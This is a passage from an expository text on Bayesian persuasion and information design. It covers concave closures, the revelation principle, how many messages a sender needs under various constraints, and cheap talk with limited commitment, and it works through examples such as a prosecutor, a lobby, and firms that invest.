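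Suppose a laboratory reports a strong match for 20 guilty defendants and 5 innocent ones, a partial match for 10 guilty and 10 innocent, and no match for the remaining 55, all innocent. The probability of guilt is 0.8 after a strong match and 0.5 after a partial one, and the judge convicts in both cases. If the laboratory reported both simply as "match", the probability of guilt would be 30/45, or two thirds, and the judge would convict the same 45 people.

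The "action" has to include everything the receiver does in response. If the judge also set the sentence, and punished more heavily after a strong match, the two reports would lead to different actions, and the laboratory could not merge them without changing what happens to the defendants.

### From messages to posteriors

The third statement in the proposition dispenses with messages altogether. Let $\hat a(\mu)$ be the action the receiver takes at posterior $\mu$. The sender's expected payoff at that posterior is

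$$\hat v(\mu)=\sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,v(\hat a(\mu),\omega),$$

so all that matters to the sender is how often each posterior arises. Let $\tau(\mu)$ be the probability of posterior $\mu$. Bayes plausibility requires that

$$\sum_\mu \tau(\mu)\,\mu=\mu_0 .$$

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction on the posteriors a sender can produce. A sender who wants the posteriors $\mu_m$ to arise with probabilities $\tau(\mu_m)$ can use the signal

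$$\pi(m\mid\omega)=\frac{\mu_m(\omega)\,\tau(\mu_m)}{\mu_0(\omega)} .$$

Bayes plausibility makes these probabilities add up to 1 in each state, and applying Bayes' rule to them gives back $\mu_m$. For the prosecutor, a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4 average to the prior of 0.3. The formula then gives $\pi(g\mid\text{innocent})=0.5\times0.6/0.7=3/7$ and $\pi(g\mid\text{guilty})=0.5\times0.6/0.3=1$, which is the investigation described above. The sender needs only finitely many posteriors, because the number of states limits how many are useful.

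### Reading the answer off a graph

The best payoff is now a matter of geometry. Plot $\hat v$ against the probability of guilt. It is 0 up to 0.5, where it jumps to 1. A signal with two messages picks two points on this graph and averages them. The horizontal position of the average is the average posterior, which has to equal the prior, and its height is the sender's expected payoff. The sender therefore wants the highest point directly above the prior that averaging can reach. Those highest points form the *concave closure* of $\hat v$, the lowest concave function lying on or above it:

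$$V(\mu)=\sup\{z : (\mu,z)\in \mathrm{co}(\hat v)\},$$

where $\mathrm{co}(\hat v)$ contains every average of points on the graph.

For the prosecutor, the closure rises in a straight line from 0 at probability 0 to 1 at probability 0.5, then stays at 1. So $V(\mu)=2\mu$ up to 0.5, and $V(0.3)=0.6$. The best investigation produces the posteriors at the two ends of the sloping line, 0 and 0.5. The prior of 0.3 is three fifths of the way from 0 to 0.5, so the higher posterior has probability 0.6.

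Persuasion benefits the sender exactly when the closure is above $\hat v$ at the prior. The prosecutor benefits at every prior between 0 and 0.5. If $\hat v$ is concave, the closure is $\hat v$ itself, and the sender gains nothing by revealing information. If $\hat v$ is convex, revealing everything is best.

Kamenica and Gentzkow use this to study a lobby group that can commission research to influence a politician. The politician wants a policy equal to the state $\omega$, a number between 0 and 1. The group wants the policy $\alpha\omega+(1-\alpha)\omega^*$, where $\omega^*$ is a fixed target above 1 and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the group's wishes follow the facts. Each side loses the square of the distance between the actual policy and the one it wants. The politician sets the policy at the expected state. Apart from terms whose average no signal can change, the group's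 payoff is then

$$(2\alpha-1)\,(\mathbb{E}_\mu[\omega])^2 .$$

If $\alpha$ is above one half, this is convex and the group commissions a study that reveals everything, with a separate recommendation for every state. If $\alpha$ is below one half, it is concave and the group commissions nothing. The target $\omega^*$ doesn't affect the choice, however extreme it is.

With only two actions, two messages are enough even if there are infinitely many states. Suppose a car's fit for a customer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the customer buys if the expected fit is at least 0.7. A test drive that revealed the exact fit would sell the car 30 percent of the time. The dealer does best with a test drive that reveals only whether the fit is above 0.4. The average fit above 0.4 is 0.7, so the dealer sells the car 60 percent of the time.

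If we plot the dealer's payoff against the expected fit, rather than against the whole posterior, and take the closure, we get $0.5/0.7$, or about 71 percent. Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that a figure found this way is only an upper bound. The dealer could reach it only if everyone who didn't buy had a fit of zero, and the prior rules that out.

### The revelation principle, premise by premise

Kamenica and Gentzkow call the step to straightforward signals "closely analogous" to the revelation principle, except that Myerson's players already have their information, while the sender designs what the receiver will know. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) makes much the same comparison, describing persuasion with many receivers as Myerson's theory of communication in games, with a designer who can inform the players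 without first having to get information from them.

Nobody reports anything to the sender, so the problem has no honesty conditions, only obedience conditions. Suppose the prosecutor's signal recommends conviction for a share $y$ of the guilty and a share $x$ of the innocent. These shares are the only two unknowns, as in Myerson's trading problem. The judge obeys "convict" if $0.3y\ge0.7x$, and "acquit" if $0.7(1-x)\ge0.3(1-y)$. The prosecutor maximises $0.3y+0.7x$ under these two conditions by choosing $y=1$ and $x=3/7$.

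| Premise | Reporting one's type | Recommending an action |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The designer applies the old rule to the messages that the reported types would have sent | The sender passes on whatever the announced signal produces |
| Free messages | Reporting a type costs nothing | A message affects payoffs only through the action |
| Availability | Every type can make every report | The sender can leave out detail |
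| Correct beliefs | Players correctly foresee one another's strategies | The receiver knows the signal and applies Bayes' rule |

Commitment keeps the prosecutor from reporting $g$ after seeing $i$. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Prosecutors would disclose evidence against the accused anyway. The possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as under full disclosure even if the sender sees the result privately and may withhold some or all of it, provided the sender can make only verifiable claims.

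The availability premise requires less of a sender than of Myerson's designer. A prosecutor with access to only three forensic tests could still merge the results of each test that lead to the same verdict. But a sender can produce every Bayes-plausible distribution only if she can generate any degree of detail. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore define the state as the result of the most informative investigation available, so that every signal is a blurred version of something the sender could find out.

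The proofs also differ in that each new incentive condition is a copy of an old one in the proof for type reports, but an average of several old ones in the merging proof. The merging proof therefore has an extra requirement that if an action is best after each of two messages, it must also be best for someone who knows only that one of the two arrived. This holds for anyone who applies Bayes' rule and maximises an expected payoff, but not for some people who update in other ways.

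### A receiver who knows something too

Suppose half the judges are lenient and convict if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, while the other half are strict and require at least 0.75. The prosecutor can't tell which kind is sitting. Evidence that raises the probability of guilt to 0.6 persuades only the lenient judges, so a simple recommendation to convict no longer describes its effect. A recommendation must now be a plan that specifies an action for each type of receiver. Judges might follow three plans in this example: all convict, only the lenient convict, or all acquit.

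Merging works for plans as it did for actions, because each type's posterior after merging is still an average of the posteriors it would have held without merging. But there can be many more plans than actions. With two verdicts and ten degrees of strictness, there are eleven plans.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the graphical method still works when $\hat v$ is averaged over the receiver's possible types. In the example, $\hat v$ is 0 below 0.5, one half from 0.5 up to 0.75, and 1 from 0.75 up. An investigation aimed at lenient judges produces $g$ in 60 cases and gets a conviction in half of them, or 30. One aimed at strict judges produces $g$ in only 40 cases but gets a conviction in all of them, so it is better for the prosecutor. A lenient judge who sees this $g$ strictly prefers to convict, so the indifference found earlier no longer holds for every receiver.

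The honesty condition returns if the prosecutor tries to do better by asking judges how strict they are and tailoring the investigation to their answers. If judges answered honestly, this would produce 60 convictions in 100 from lenient judges and 40 from strict ones. But lenient judges would all claim to be strict, because they would reach 90 just verdicts in 100 with the investigation meant for strict judges and only 70 with the one meant for them.

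Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) prove in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* that when the receiver has two actions and payoffs are linear in the state, a single signal for all types can achieve whatever a sender could achieve by asking for the receiver's type. Their supplement shows that with more than two actions this equivalence generally fails, and a sender who asks can achieve strictly more. When several players have private types, the sender faces the same problem as Myerson's mediator, which is that a player can lie about their type and then disobey the recommendation. *Information Design with Elicitation* (2023) shows that in such settings the sender can't treat getting players to report their types and choosing recommendations as separate problems.

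### Several receivers

Some cases with many receivers are easy. If each receiver cares only about their own action, and the sender's payoff is a sum over receivers, the sender can send separate messages and solve a separate problem for each receiver. If the sender can only make public statements, all receivers hold the same posterior, and $\hat v$ can be the sender's expected payoff from the actions they take at that posterior.

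The difficult case is private messages to receivers who care about one another's actions, because a receiver's posterior about the state no longer determines what the receiver does. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a bidder in an auction, who may bid differently on the same beliefs about the object depending on whether rival bidders are well informed. The sender therefore can't simply choose a distribution of posteriors about the state. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva recovered a version of the concave closure in *On Information Design in Games* (2020) by including each player's beliefs about the others' beliefs.

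Recommendations still work in this case if the sender can choose which equilibrium the receivers play. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two firms that may invest in a project. The state is equally likely to be good or bad, and a firm that doesn't invest gets 0.

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 invests alone | 2 | −7 |
| Firm 1 invests along with firm 2 | 5 | −4 |
| Firm 2 invests alone | 1 | −8 |
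| Firm 2 invests along with firm 1 | 4 | −5 |

A sender who wants as much investment as possible should always tell firm 1 to invest. It should tell firm 2 to invest whenever the state is good, and with probability $\tfrac45$ when it is bad. When firm 2 is told to invest, it believes the state is good with probability $\tfrac59$, so its expected payoff from investing is $\tfrac59\times4-\tfrac49\times5=0$ if firm 1 also invests. Both firms are willing to obey, and the expected number of firms that invest is 1.9.

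### When the sender cannot choose the equilibrium

The same recommendations have another equilibrium, in which neither firm ever invests. If firm 2 ignores its recommendation and never invests, firm 1 expects $\tfrac12\times2-\tfrac12\times7=-2.5$ from investing, so it doesn't invest either. Firm 2 would also lose by investing alone. Myerson's designer faced the same problem of multiple equilibria with the two bridge inspectors. With a single receiver, the problem can arise only when the receiver is indifferent between actions, but with interacting receivers it can ruin the sender's plan.

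Morris and colleagues determine what a sender can guarantee when the receivers play the equilibrium that is worst for the sender. Their condition, *sequential obedience*, uses a hypothetical process in which the sender advises firms to invest one after another, in an order that may be random. Each firm must strictly want to invest even if it expects only the firms before it to invest. In the example, the sender can then get as close as it likes to an average of 1.5 investing firms. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) notes that a sender who expects the worst equilibrium typically can't reach the best payoff exactly.

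To bring this about, Morris and colleagues use infinitely many messages, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A firm that gets message 1 is almost sure that the state is good and invests whatever the other firm does. That gives a firm that gets message 2 enough reason to invest, and so on up the list.

Zeng's *Persuasion of interacting receivers* (2026) showed that three messages per firm get equally close. Two of them, called "strong" and "mild" here, lead to investment. In 72 cases, half of them good, the sender distributes the messages as follows, except that it makes the cases marked with an asterisk very slightly rarer and tells both firms not to invest in the cases this frees up.

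| State | Message to firm 1 | Message to firm 2 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Strong | Mild | 28 |
| Good | Mild | Strong | 8 |
| Bad | Strong | Mild | 8* |
| Bad | Mild | Strong | 1* |
| Bad | Mild | Mild | 9 |
| Bad | Don't invest | Don't invest | 18 |

Without the slight adjustment, a firm that hears "strong" would break even by investing alone, since $28\times2-8\times7=0$ for firm 1 and $8\times1-1\times8=0$ for firm 2. The adjustment makes investing strictly better, so each firm invests after "strong", whatever it expects of the other. Firm 2 can then count on firm 1 to invest when firm 1 hears "strong". This is enough for firm 2 to break even after "mild", even if firm 1 does nothing after "mild", since $28\times4-8\times5-9\times8=0$. Firm 1 can therefore count on firm 2 in every case where firm 1 hears "mild", and it also breaks even, since $8\times5-10\times4=0$. The adjustment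 turns these break-even payoffs into small gains, which eliminates the equilibrium without investment.

Merging "strong" and "mild" into a single "invest" would bring it back. Each firm would know only that the state was good in 36 cases out of 54. That is enough to make investing worthwhile if the other firm invests, so the merged recommendation passes the obedience test. But firm 1 would lose an average of 1 by investing alone, and firm 2 an average of 2, so both might stay out. The merging proof shows that an action remains a best reply to what the others did before the merge, but a sender who fears the worst equilibrium needs it to remain the only reasonable reply.

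Zeng's theorem gives conditions under which merging is safe in such settings. In the theorem, each receiver's possible beliefs, including those about other receivers' actions and beliefs, are divided into cells. The sender tells each receiver which cell their belief falls in and recommends an action. This preserves the outcome of any equilibrium if the cells satisfy two conditions. First, the cells must be separated by straight boundaries, so that an average of beliefs from one cell stays in that cell. Second, if a cell for one receiver depends on what another receiver believes, it may depend only on which cell the other receiver's belief falls in.

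An example shows why the second condition matters. Receiver 1 acts if they think a certain state is at least 60 percent likely. Receiver 2 acts only if there is a high enough chance that receiver 1 is at least 80 percent sure of that state. If the sender merges a message that leaves receiver 1 with 80 percent confidence with one that leaves them with 60 percent, receiver 1 still acts. But receiver 1 is never 80 percent sure, so receiver 2 stops acting.

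Plain recommendations are enough when the cells that correspond to actions already satisfy both conditions. This holds for voters who choose whichever policy they think better, without considering whether their vote will be decisive. Recommendations may not be enough if people care directly about what they believe, even when the sender chooses the equilibrium. Zeng describes someone who acts generously either when their behaviour is probably private and the other person is probably generous, or when neither is probable. The thresholds are 0.8 for privacy and 0.5 for the other person's generosity. One message puts the two probabilities at 0.8 and 1, another puts both at 0.5, and each leads to a generous act. Merging the two messages into one recommendation gives probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.54. Privacy is then too unlikely for the first case and generosity too likely for the second, so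 the person acts selfishly.

The theorem doesn't cover every way receivers might settle on an equilibrium. If they choose the equilibrium that is best for them as a group, predicting how a receiver responds to a given belief requires first finding all the equilibria of every possible signal. Zeng's method then provides no rule for merging messages.

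## Why as many messages as states are enough for the best result

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove in a web appendix that, with a single receiver, a committed sender can achieve the best result with no more messages than there are actions or states, whichever is fewer.

The previous section showed that as many messages as actions are enough, because the sender can merge messages that lead to the same action. The proof that as many messages as states are enough uses geometry rather than the revelation principle. It depends on how many points one has to average to reach a given point.

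### One dimension per state

With $n$ states, a posterior is a list of $n$ probabilities that add up to 1, so the first $n-1$ determine the last. Each message is therefore a point in $n$ dimensions, given by those $n-1$ probabilities and the sender's expected payoff $\hat v(\mu)$ at that posterior. As before, a signal corresponds to an average of such points, and the best signal gives the highest average directly above the prior, which lies on the concave closure.

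By Carathéodory's theorem, any point that is an average of points from some set in $d$ dimensions is an average of at most $d+1$ of them. Here $d=n$, so the theorem gives a bound of $n+1$ messages, one more than the number of states.

The Fenchel-Bunt theorem reduces the number of points needed by one, to $n$, if the set is connected or has at most $n$ separate pieces. The payoff graph may be in many pieces, since the sender's payoff jumps wherever the receiver switches actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore apply the theorem to the region on or below the graph. This region is connected because any two points in it can be joined by a path that goes straight down from the first point to a level below all the payoffs, then sideways, then up to the second.

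So the best point is an average of at most $n$ points in that region. Every point with positive weight in this average must be on the graph. If one were below it, raising it to the graph would raise the average, and the sender would get more than the best attainable payoff. Each of these points corresponds to a posterior that the sender can produce.

With two states, the argument can be drawn in two dimensions, with the probability of guilt on the horizontal axis and the sender's payoff on the vertical one. Carathéodory's theorem gives three points, the corners of a triangle that contains the average. The sender wants the highest point of the triangle above the prior. That point is on an edge, so the two corners at the ends of that edge are enough to produce it. With three states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle and the payoff is the height above it. The four points given by the theorem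 then form a pyramid, and the best point is on one of its faces, so the three corners of that face are enough.

### Discarding a surplus message

Aybas and Turkel give a more elementary argument, which also shows how to remove a surplus message. If there are more posteriors than states, the sender can shift probability among them without changing their average. The receiver's action after each message stays the same, so the sender's payoff changes at a constant rate during the shift. Reversing the shift reverses the change, so at least one direction doesn't lower the payoff. The sender can keep shifting in that direction until some message has probability zero.

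The laboratory from the previous section reported a strong match in 25 cases out of 100, a partial match in 20 and no match in 55, with probabilities of guilt of 0.8, 0.5 and 0. Five strong matches and three cases without a match include four guilty defendants in total, the same number as eight partial matches. The laboratory can therefore report those five strong matches and three cases without a match as partial matches. The judge used to convict in five of these eight cases and now convicts in all eight. After five such changes there are no strong matches left, and the laboratory reports 60 partial matches and 40 cases without a match, which is the best investigation for the prosecutor. In other problems the procedure may stop short of the best signal, but it never makes the sender worse off.

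Both proofs require only that the posterior determines the sender's payoff, whatever the receiver's reason for choosing an action. The bound can therefore hold even when recommending actions is not enough. *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (2026) considers a receiver who is not risk-neutral. The revelation principle fails for such a receiver, but the sender still needs no more messages than states.

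### A case that needs every message

The bound can't be lowered in general. Suppose three states are equally likely, and the sender and the receiver each gain 1 if the receiver names the true state. With three messages, the sender can reveal the state, and both get 1.

With two messages, they get at most two thirds. After message $m$ the receiver names some state $a_m$. The probability that $m$ arrives and the answer is right is

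$$\tfrac13\,\pi(m\mid a_m)\le\tfrac13,$$

so each message contributes at most one third. The sender can reach two thirds by using one message for the first state and the other for the remaining two. The conflict of interest usual in persuasion plays no part in this loss, since both sides want the same thing. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi (2020), in *Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints*, use the same payoff, the largest of the posterior probabilities, to show that the bound is tight for any number of states.

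### An outcome that two messages cannot reproduce

The bound on the number of messages applies to the sender's best payoff, and a signal that achieves this payoff within the bound may lead to different actions from the signal it replaces. Suppose half of a school's graduates are strong and half are weak. An employer rejects those it knows to be weak, gives permanent jobs to those it knows to be strong, and offers a trial period to those equally likely to be either. The school reveals whether each graduate in a randomly chosen half is strong or weak, and gives the rest the same uninformative grade. The employer's posterior belief that a graduate is strong is then 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter.

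There are only two states, but two grades can't reproduce this outcome, because the employer responds to the three grades in three different ways.

A school that wants only its highest payoff loses nothing by using just two grades. Suppose it cares only about what the employer does. Let $t$ be its payoff from a trial, and $w$ the average of its payoffs from a rejection and a permanent job. The three-grade rule gives it $\tfrac12t+\tfrac12w$. It could get $t$ by giving everybody the same grade, or $w$ by using two grades to reveal everyone's type. The larger of $t$ and $w$ is at least their average, so one of these rules does at least as well as the three-grade rule.

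The three-grade rule is a mixture of those two simpler rules. A sender who is free to pick the better of the two has no reason to mix them, but an additional requirement can give the sender a reason to do so.

### Requirements that hold on average

Laws, budgets and rival sources of information may limit what a sender can do. Many of these limits apply to an average over all messages. An advertising platform, for example, might have to limit how much advertisers learn about its users on average. Such a constraint has the form

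$$\sum_m \tau(\mu_m)\,g(\mu_m)\ \ge\ \gamma,$$

where $\tau(\mu_m)$ is the probability of posterior $\mu_m$, the function $g$ measures what the constraint is about, and $\gamma$ is the required level.

Doval and Skreta (2021) prove in *Constrained Information Design* that with $K$ constraints of this kind, an optimal signal needs at most $n+K$ messages. Each constraint adds a number, $g(\mu)$, to the description of every message, and so adds a dimension to the space of points being averaged. Inequality constraints that are slack at the optimum don't count toward $K$.

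Babichenko and colleagues show that the extra messages can be necessary for any number of states and constraints. In the smallest case of their construction, two states are equally likely. The sender gets 1 when the receiver is left exactly undecided, ½ when the receiver is certain of the state, and 0 otherwise. The sender may leave the receiver undecided at most half of the time. Without this limit, the sender would say nothing and get 1. With it, the best signal is to say nothing half of the time and reveal the state the other half, for a payoff of ¾. This takes three messages, which produce the posteriors 0, 0.5 and 1, as in the school example. Since the posteriors have to average to 0.5, a sender with only two messages can't leave the receiver undecided after one without doing so after the other, which would exceed the limit. The sender's best option is then to reveal the state, for a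 payoff of ½.

Even one constraint can make an extra message necessary, as Le Treust and Tomala (2017) found in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*. A standard way of handling a constraint is to put a penalty on whatever it limits and subtract that penalty from the sender's payoff. For any given penalty, the result is an ordinary persuasion problem, for which $n$ messages are enough. They may not be enough for the original problem, because the right penalty is itself part of the solution. In the example just given, the right penalty is ½ for each time the receiver stays undecided. Saying nothing and revealing everything are then both worth ½, so the penalty alone doesn't determine which to use. Only a mixture of the two meets the limit exactly, and the mixture needs a third message.

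The extra message is often unnecessary. In one of Doval and Skreta's examples, the judge has time for either the prosecutor's evidence or another source, so the prosecutor's investigation has to be at least as useful to the judge as that source. If the other source would lead to 80 just verdicts in 100, the prosecutor's best response is an investigation that leads to the conviction of all 30 guilty defendants and 20 innocent ones. The constraint reduces the number of convictions from the earlier 60 to 50. The general bound allows three messages here, but two are enough, because merging all the results that lead to conviction into one message changes neither the number of convictions nor the number of just verdicts.

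The theorem is more useful when the receiver has many actions. Suppose a sender offers a menu of signals to a receiver whose type is private, with one signal meant for each of $M$ types. Each signal must be good enough for its intended type, and none of the other $M-1$ types may prefer it to their own. Each signal therefore faces $M$ constraints and needs at most $n+M$ messages, even if the receiver's action can be any number.

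### Requirements that hold for every message

A limit on each message separately only rules out certain posteriors, and the sender must make the ones it uses average to the prior. The limit adds no other average to satisfy, and Babichenko and colleagues prove that the sender still needs no more messages than states.

Such a limit can nevertheless reduce the sender's payoff much more than one that applies only on average. In another of their examples, two states are equally likely, and $p$ is the receiver's posterior probability of the second one. The sender gets $2p-1$ if $p$ is above one half, and nothing otherwise. Suppose $p$ may not exceed 0.6. If this limit applies only on average, it has no effect, because $p$ always averages 0.5. The sender reveals the state and gets ½. If the limit applies to every message, the best posteriors are 0 and 0.6. The higher one occurs with probability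 5/6 and gives the sender 0.2, so the sender gets only 1/6 on average. The stricter limit reduces the payoff by two thirds without increasing the number of messages.

Constraints also affect the argument that one message per action is enough. Merging messages that lead to the same action changes the posteriors, so a constraint on beliefs may hold before the merger and fail after it. For example, a school required to give employers some minimum amount of information about its graduates could break that rule by replacing its grades with plain recommendations. Babichenko and colleagues point out that a list of recommendations doesn't contain enough information to tell whether such a constraint holds.

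### What a missing message costs

Some senders have fewer messages than the bound, like the loan officer with only two grades. For a sender with $k$ messages, Aybas and Turkel replace the concave closure with the highest point reachable by averaging at most $k$ points on the payoff graph. With three states and two messages, both posteriors must be on a straight line through the prior. The sender in effect chooses a line across the triangle of beliefs and solves a two-state problem along it.

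Suppose an online shop sells three products, exactly one of which suits any given customer. Product A suits half of the customers, and B and C suit a quarter each. The shop knows which product suits each customer and earns the same from every sale. Customers buy a product only if they are sure enough that it suits them.

If customers need to be 70 percent sure that a product suits them before they buy it, two labels are enough to sell to everyone. The shop gives label "A" to all the customers who need A and two thirds of those who need C. Everyone else gets label "B". Customers with either label are 75 percent sure that the product it names suits them. A third label would not help the shop, although it would help the customers who need C.

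If customers need to be 80 percent sure, two labels can no longer sell to everyone, because A and B together suit only 75 percent of customers. One label has to go to people who will buy nothing. The shop does best by recommending A to everyone it suits and to a quarter of the others. Customers who get that recommendation are exactly 80 percent sure, and the shop sells to 62.5 percent of all customers. A third label would raise that to 100 percent.

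Aybas and Turkel solve all problems of this kind. Let $T$ be the required confidence and $S_k$ the combined prior probability of the $k$ most likely states. With $k$ messages, where $k$ is at least 2, the probability of a sale is

$$V(k)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S_k\ge T,\\[2pt] S_{k-1}/T & \text{if } S_k<T.\end{cases}$$

The formula reflects the limited prior probability of each state. A message can lead to a sale only if it puts a probability of at least $T$ on one state. If the $k$ most likely states don't have enough prior probability between them, one message can't lead to a sale.

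They also bound the loss from removing a message in any persuasion problem. If the sender's lowest possible payoff is set to zero, going from $k+1$ messages to $k$ reduces the sender's payoff by at most a fraction $2/(k+1)$. The two messages that contribute least to the payoff together account for at most that fraction of it. If the sender merges them, the merged message contributes at least zero, and the other contributions don't change. The sender therefore loses at most a fifth of the payoff when going from ten messages to nine, but can lose two thirds when going from three to two.

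Having one fewer label can reduce sales by two thirds. Suppose a shop has four products, which suit 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent of customers, and customers buy a product only if they are at least 90 percent sure it suits them. With three labels, one for each of the first three products, the shop can divide the customers suited to the fourth product evenly among them and sell to everyone. With two labels, the shop has to use one for people who won't buy, and can sell to only a third of customers with the other.

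Aybas and Turkel relate their model to credit ratings, citing a 2012 study by Griffin and Tang of 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debts divided into slices with separate ratings. On average, 75.5 percent of each deal was rated AAA, while the rating agency's model implied 63.4 percent. Aybas and Turkel consider this consistent with a sender who fills the top category until it only just convinces investors. But the same study is evidence against that reading, because only 1.3 percent of the AAA slices issued before April 2007 met the agency's published default criterion for AAA. A committed sender would have followed the published rule, and investors would have known how weak some AAA slices were.

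### Many decisions and a narrow channel

A sender can need far fewer messages than there are states when one set of messages has to serve many separate decisions. Le Treust and Tomala consider a firm that wants investors to approve its projects. Each project is good or bad with equal probability, independently of the others. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they approve a project only if they are at least seven eighths sure it is good. With a separate two-valued message for each project, the firm recommends all the good ones and a seventh of the bad ones, and gets four sevenths of its projects approved.

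Now suppose the firm has only one two-valued message for every two projects. The best rule is to recommend both projects whenever both are good and one time in six when only one is good, and otherwise to recommend neither. This rule recommends a third of all pairs. Each project in a recommended pair is good with probability seven eighths, so investors approve both. If the firm instead used the message for one project and said nothing about the other, investors would approve only two sevenths of all projects.

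Tying more projects together helps further. With 20 projects there are more than a million states, since each project may be good or bad, but ten two-valued messages have only 1,024 combinations. Yet as the number of projects grows, still with half as many messages, the share approved can come arbitrarily close to 0.519, or 91 percent of what unlimited communication achieves. What matters in such large problems is how much uncertainty the messages can remove. Le Treust and Tomala measure uncertainty by *entropy*,

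$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit when the chances are even and 0 when the answer is certain. A two-valued message can remove at most one bit, so the firm can remove half a bit per project on average. Let $\lambda$ be the share of projects that it recommends and $p$ the probability that one of the others is good. The best combination satisfies

$$\tfrac78\lambda+(1-\lambda)p=\tfrac12,\qquad \lambda H\!\left(\tfrac78\right)+(1-\lambda)H(p)=\tfrac12.$$

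The first equation is Bayes plausibility, and the second says that half a bit of uncertainty remains. The solution has $p\approx0.095$ and $\lambda\approx0.519$.

The same method applies when messages are garbled. Suppose each two-valued message has a one-in-four chance of being reversed before it reaches the investors. With a single project and a single message, they can never be more than 75 percent sure, so they approve nothing. If there are many projects and equally many messages, the firm can spread its recommendations over the whole sequence of messages so that investors can correct most of the errors. As the number of projects grows, the share approved approaches 0.298.

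Because the limit on how much uncertainty the messages can remove applies to an average, one additional message can be worthwhile. Suppose each of many cases has two projects, exactly one of which is good, and the investors can fund one or neither. The firm wants them to fund one but doesn't care which. With the same noise as before and only two kinds of recommendation, the firm can get funding in about 29.8% of cases. The best rule uses three. The firm recommends the first project in some cases and the second in equally many, and makes no recommendation in the rest, which saves capacity for the cases where it makes one. This raises the share to about 41.3%.

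In such problems, the sender needs at most as many different recommendations as there are actions, or as there are states plus one, whichever is smaller. The limit based on actions still holds under this particular constraint because merging two recommendations that lead to the same action reveals less information, and so uses less of the channel's capacity.

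## Cheap talk and limited commitment: how many messages are needed

The message counts so far assume that someone keeps to an announced rule. When nobody has fully committed, the receiver does what seems best after getting the message, and the sender anticipates this. With a single informed sender, as many messages as types are still enough to reproduce every efficient combination of payoffs to the sender and one receiver, but the sender may not always report honestly. Each additional person whose payoff must be preserved can require one more message.

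### Why an honest report invites exploitation

In the simulation proof, the designer applies the old rule to the old messages even after learning everybody's type. Bester and Strausz (2003), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication*, give an example of a designer who can't promise this. An employer hires a worker of one of two equally likely types, called here a novice and an expert. The contract can specify a wage for each message, but the employer chooses the speed of work only after receiving the message. At speed $y$, the payoffs before the wage are as follows.

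| | Employer | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | $10y-y^2$ | $-y^2/5$ |
| Expert | $10y-y^2/4$ | $-y^2/6$ |

An employer who knows the type sets a speed of 5 for a novice and 20 for an expert.

Suppose the contract pays 5 after one message and 20 after another. In equilibrium, experts always send the high-wage message, while novices send each message half the time. After the high-wage message, the employer believes the worker is a novice with probability one third, and the best speed is then 10. Novices get nothing from either message, since $5-\tfrac{25}{5}=0$ and $20-\tfrac{100}{5}=0$, so they are willing to randomise. Experts get about 3.3 from the high-wage message and 0.8 from the other.

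Now suppose the employer asks for the worker's type and picks the old message on the worker's behalf. An honest expert still earns a wage of 20, but the employer now knows that the worker is an expert and demands a speed of 20 instead of 10. The extra speed raises the expert's effort cost to 66.7, a net loss of 46.7, so the expert would rather pose as a novice. In the simulation proof, lying doesn't help because it leads to another type's message, which the worker had no reason to send in the old mechanism. But the employer chose the old speeds with less information than an honest report provides.

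The employer can still get complete honesty by raising the expert's wage to 67.5, which compensates experts for how the employer will use their answers. This gives the employer 26.25 on average, less than the 27.5 from the equilibrium in which novices randomise. If the employer could also commit to the speeds, the best contract would give it about 40.1.

### One agent: enough messages, but not always honest ones

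Bester and Strausz's 2001 theorem covers a *principal*, a designer with limited commitment, who deals with one informed agent. It applies to *incentive-efficient* equilibria, where no other equilibrium with the same message set gives the principal more while giving each type of agent the same. For any such equilibrium, whatever messages it uses, there is a direct mechanism with an equilibrium in which each type gets the same payoff and the principal gets at least as much. In this equilibrium, telling the truth is among each type's best choices, but a type may also lie some of the time, as the novices do above.

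In the terms of the first section, this result is weaker than reproducing every combination of payoffs, because it covers only the efficient ones. It is stronger than reproducing the principal's best payoff, because it also preserves each type's payoff. It doesn't guarantee the same outcomes.

Evans and Reiche (2007), in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, present the proof as a change in how often the agent sends each message. Let $q_i(m)$ be the probability that type $i$ sends message $m$. Choose a multiplier $\lambda_m\ge 0$ for each message, the same for all types, and let type $i$ now send $m$ with probability $\lambda_m q_i(m)$. The multipliers must satisfy

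$$\sum_m \lambda_m\,q_i(m)=1\quad\text{for every type } i.$$

Every type has scaled its probability of sending $m$ by the same factor, so the principal's posterior and best response after $m$ don't change. Each type uses only messages that it used before, and those were equally good for it, so its payoff doesn't change either.

Only the principal's average payoff can change, and it changes in proportion to the multipliers. The multipliers all equal 1 in the original equilibrium, so they can move in either direction. If some change lowered the principal's payoff, a small change in the opposite direction would raise it, and the equilibrium would not have been efficient. The principal's payoff is therefore the same for all permitted multipliers. By Carathéodory's theorem, some permitted choice has no more nonzero multipliers than there are types. Evans and Reiche add that the remaining messages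 can then be named after types so that each type sends its own name with positive probability. Reporting truthfully is then one of that type's best choices.

In cheap talk, the principal has no contract and only reacts to the message. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same argument to show that as many messages as states are enough to reproduce the sender's average payoff in any equilibrium, efficient or not. A sender without commitment must be indifferent among all the messages it uses in a given state, so dropping some doesn't change its payoff. This can fail with commitment, because the sender may strictly prefer one of its messages to another.

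### Messages that recommend a coin toss

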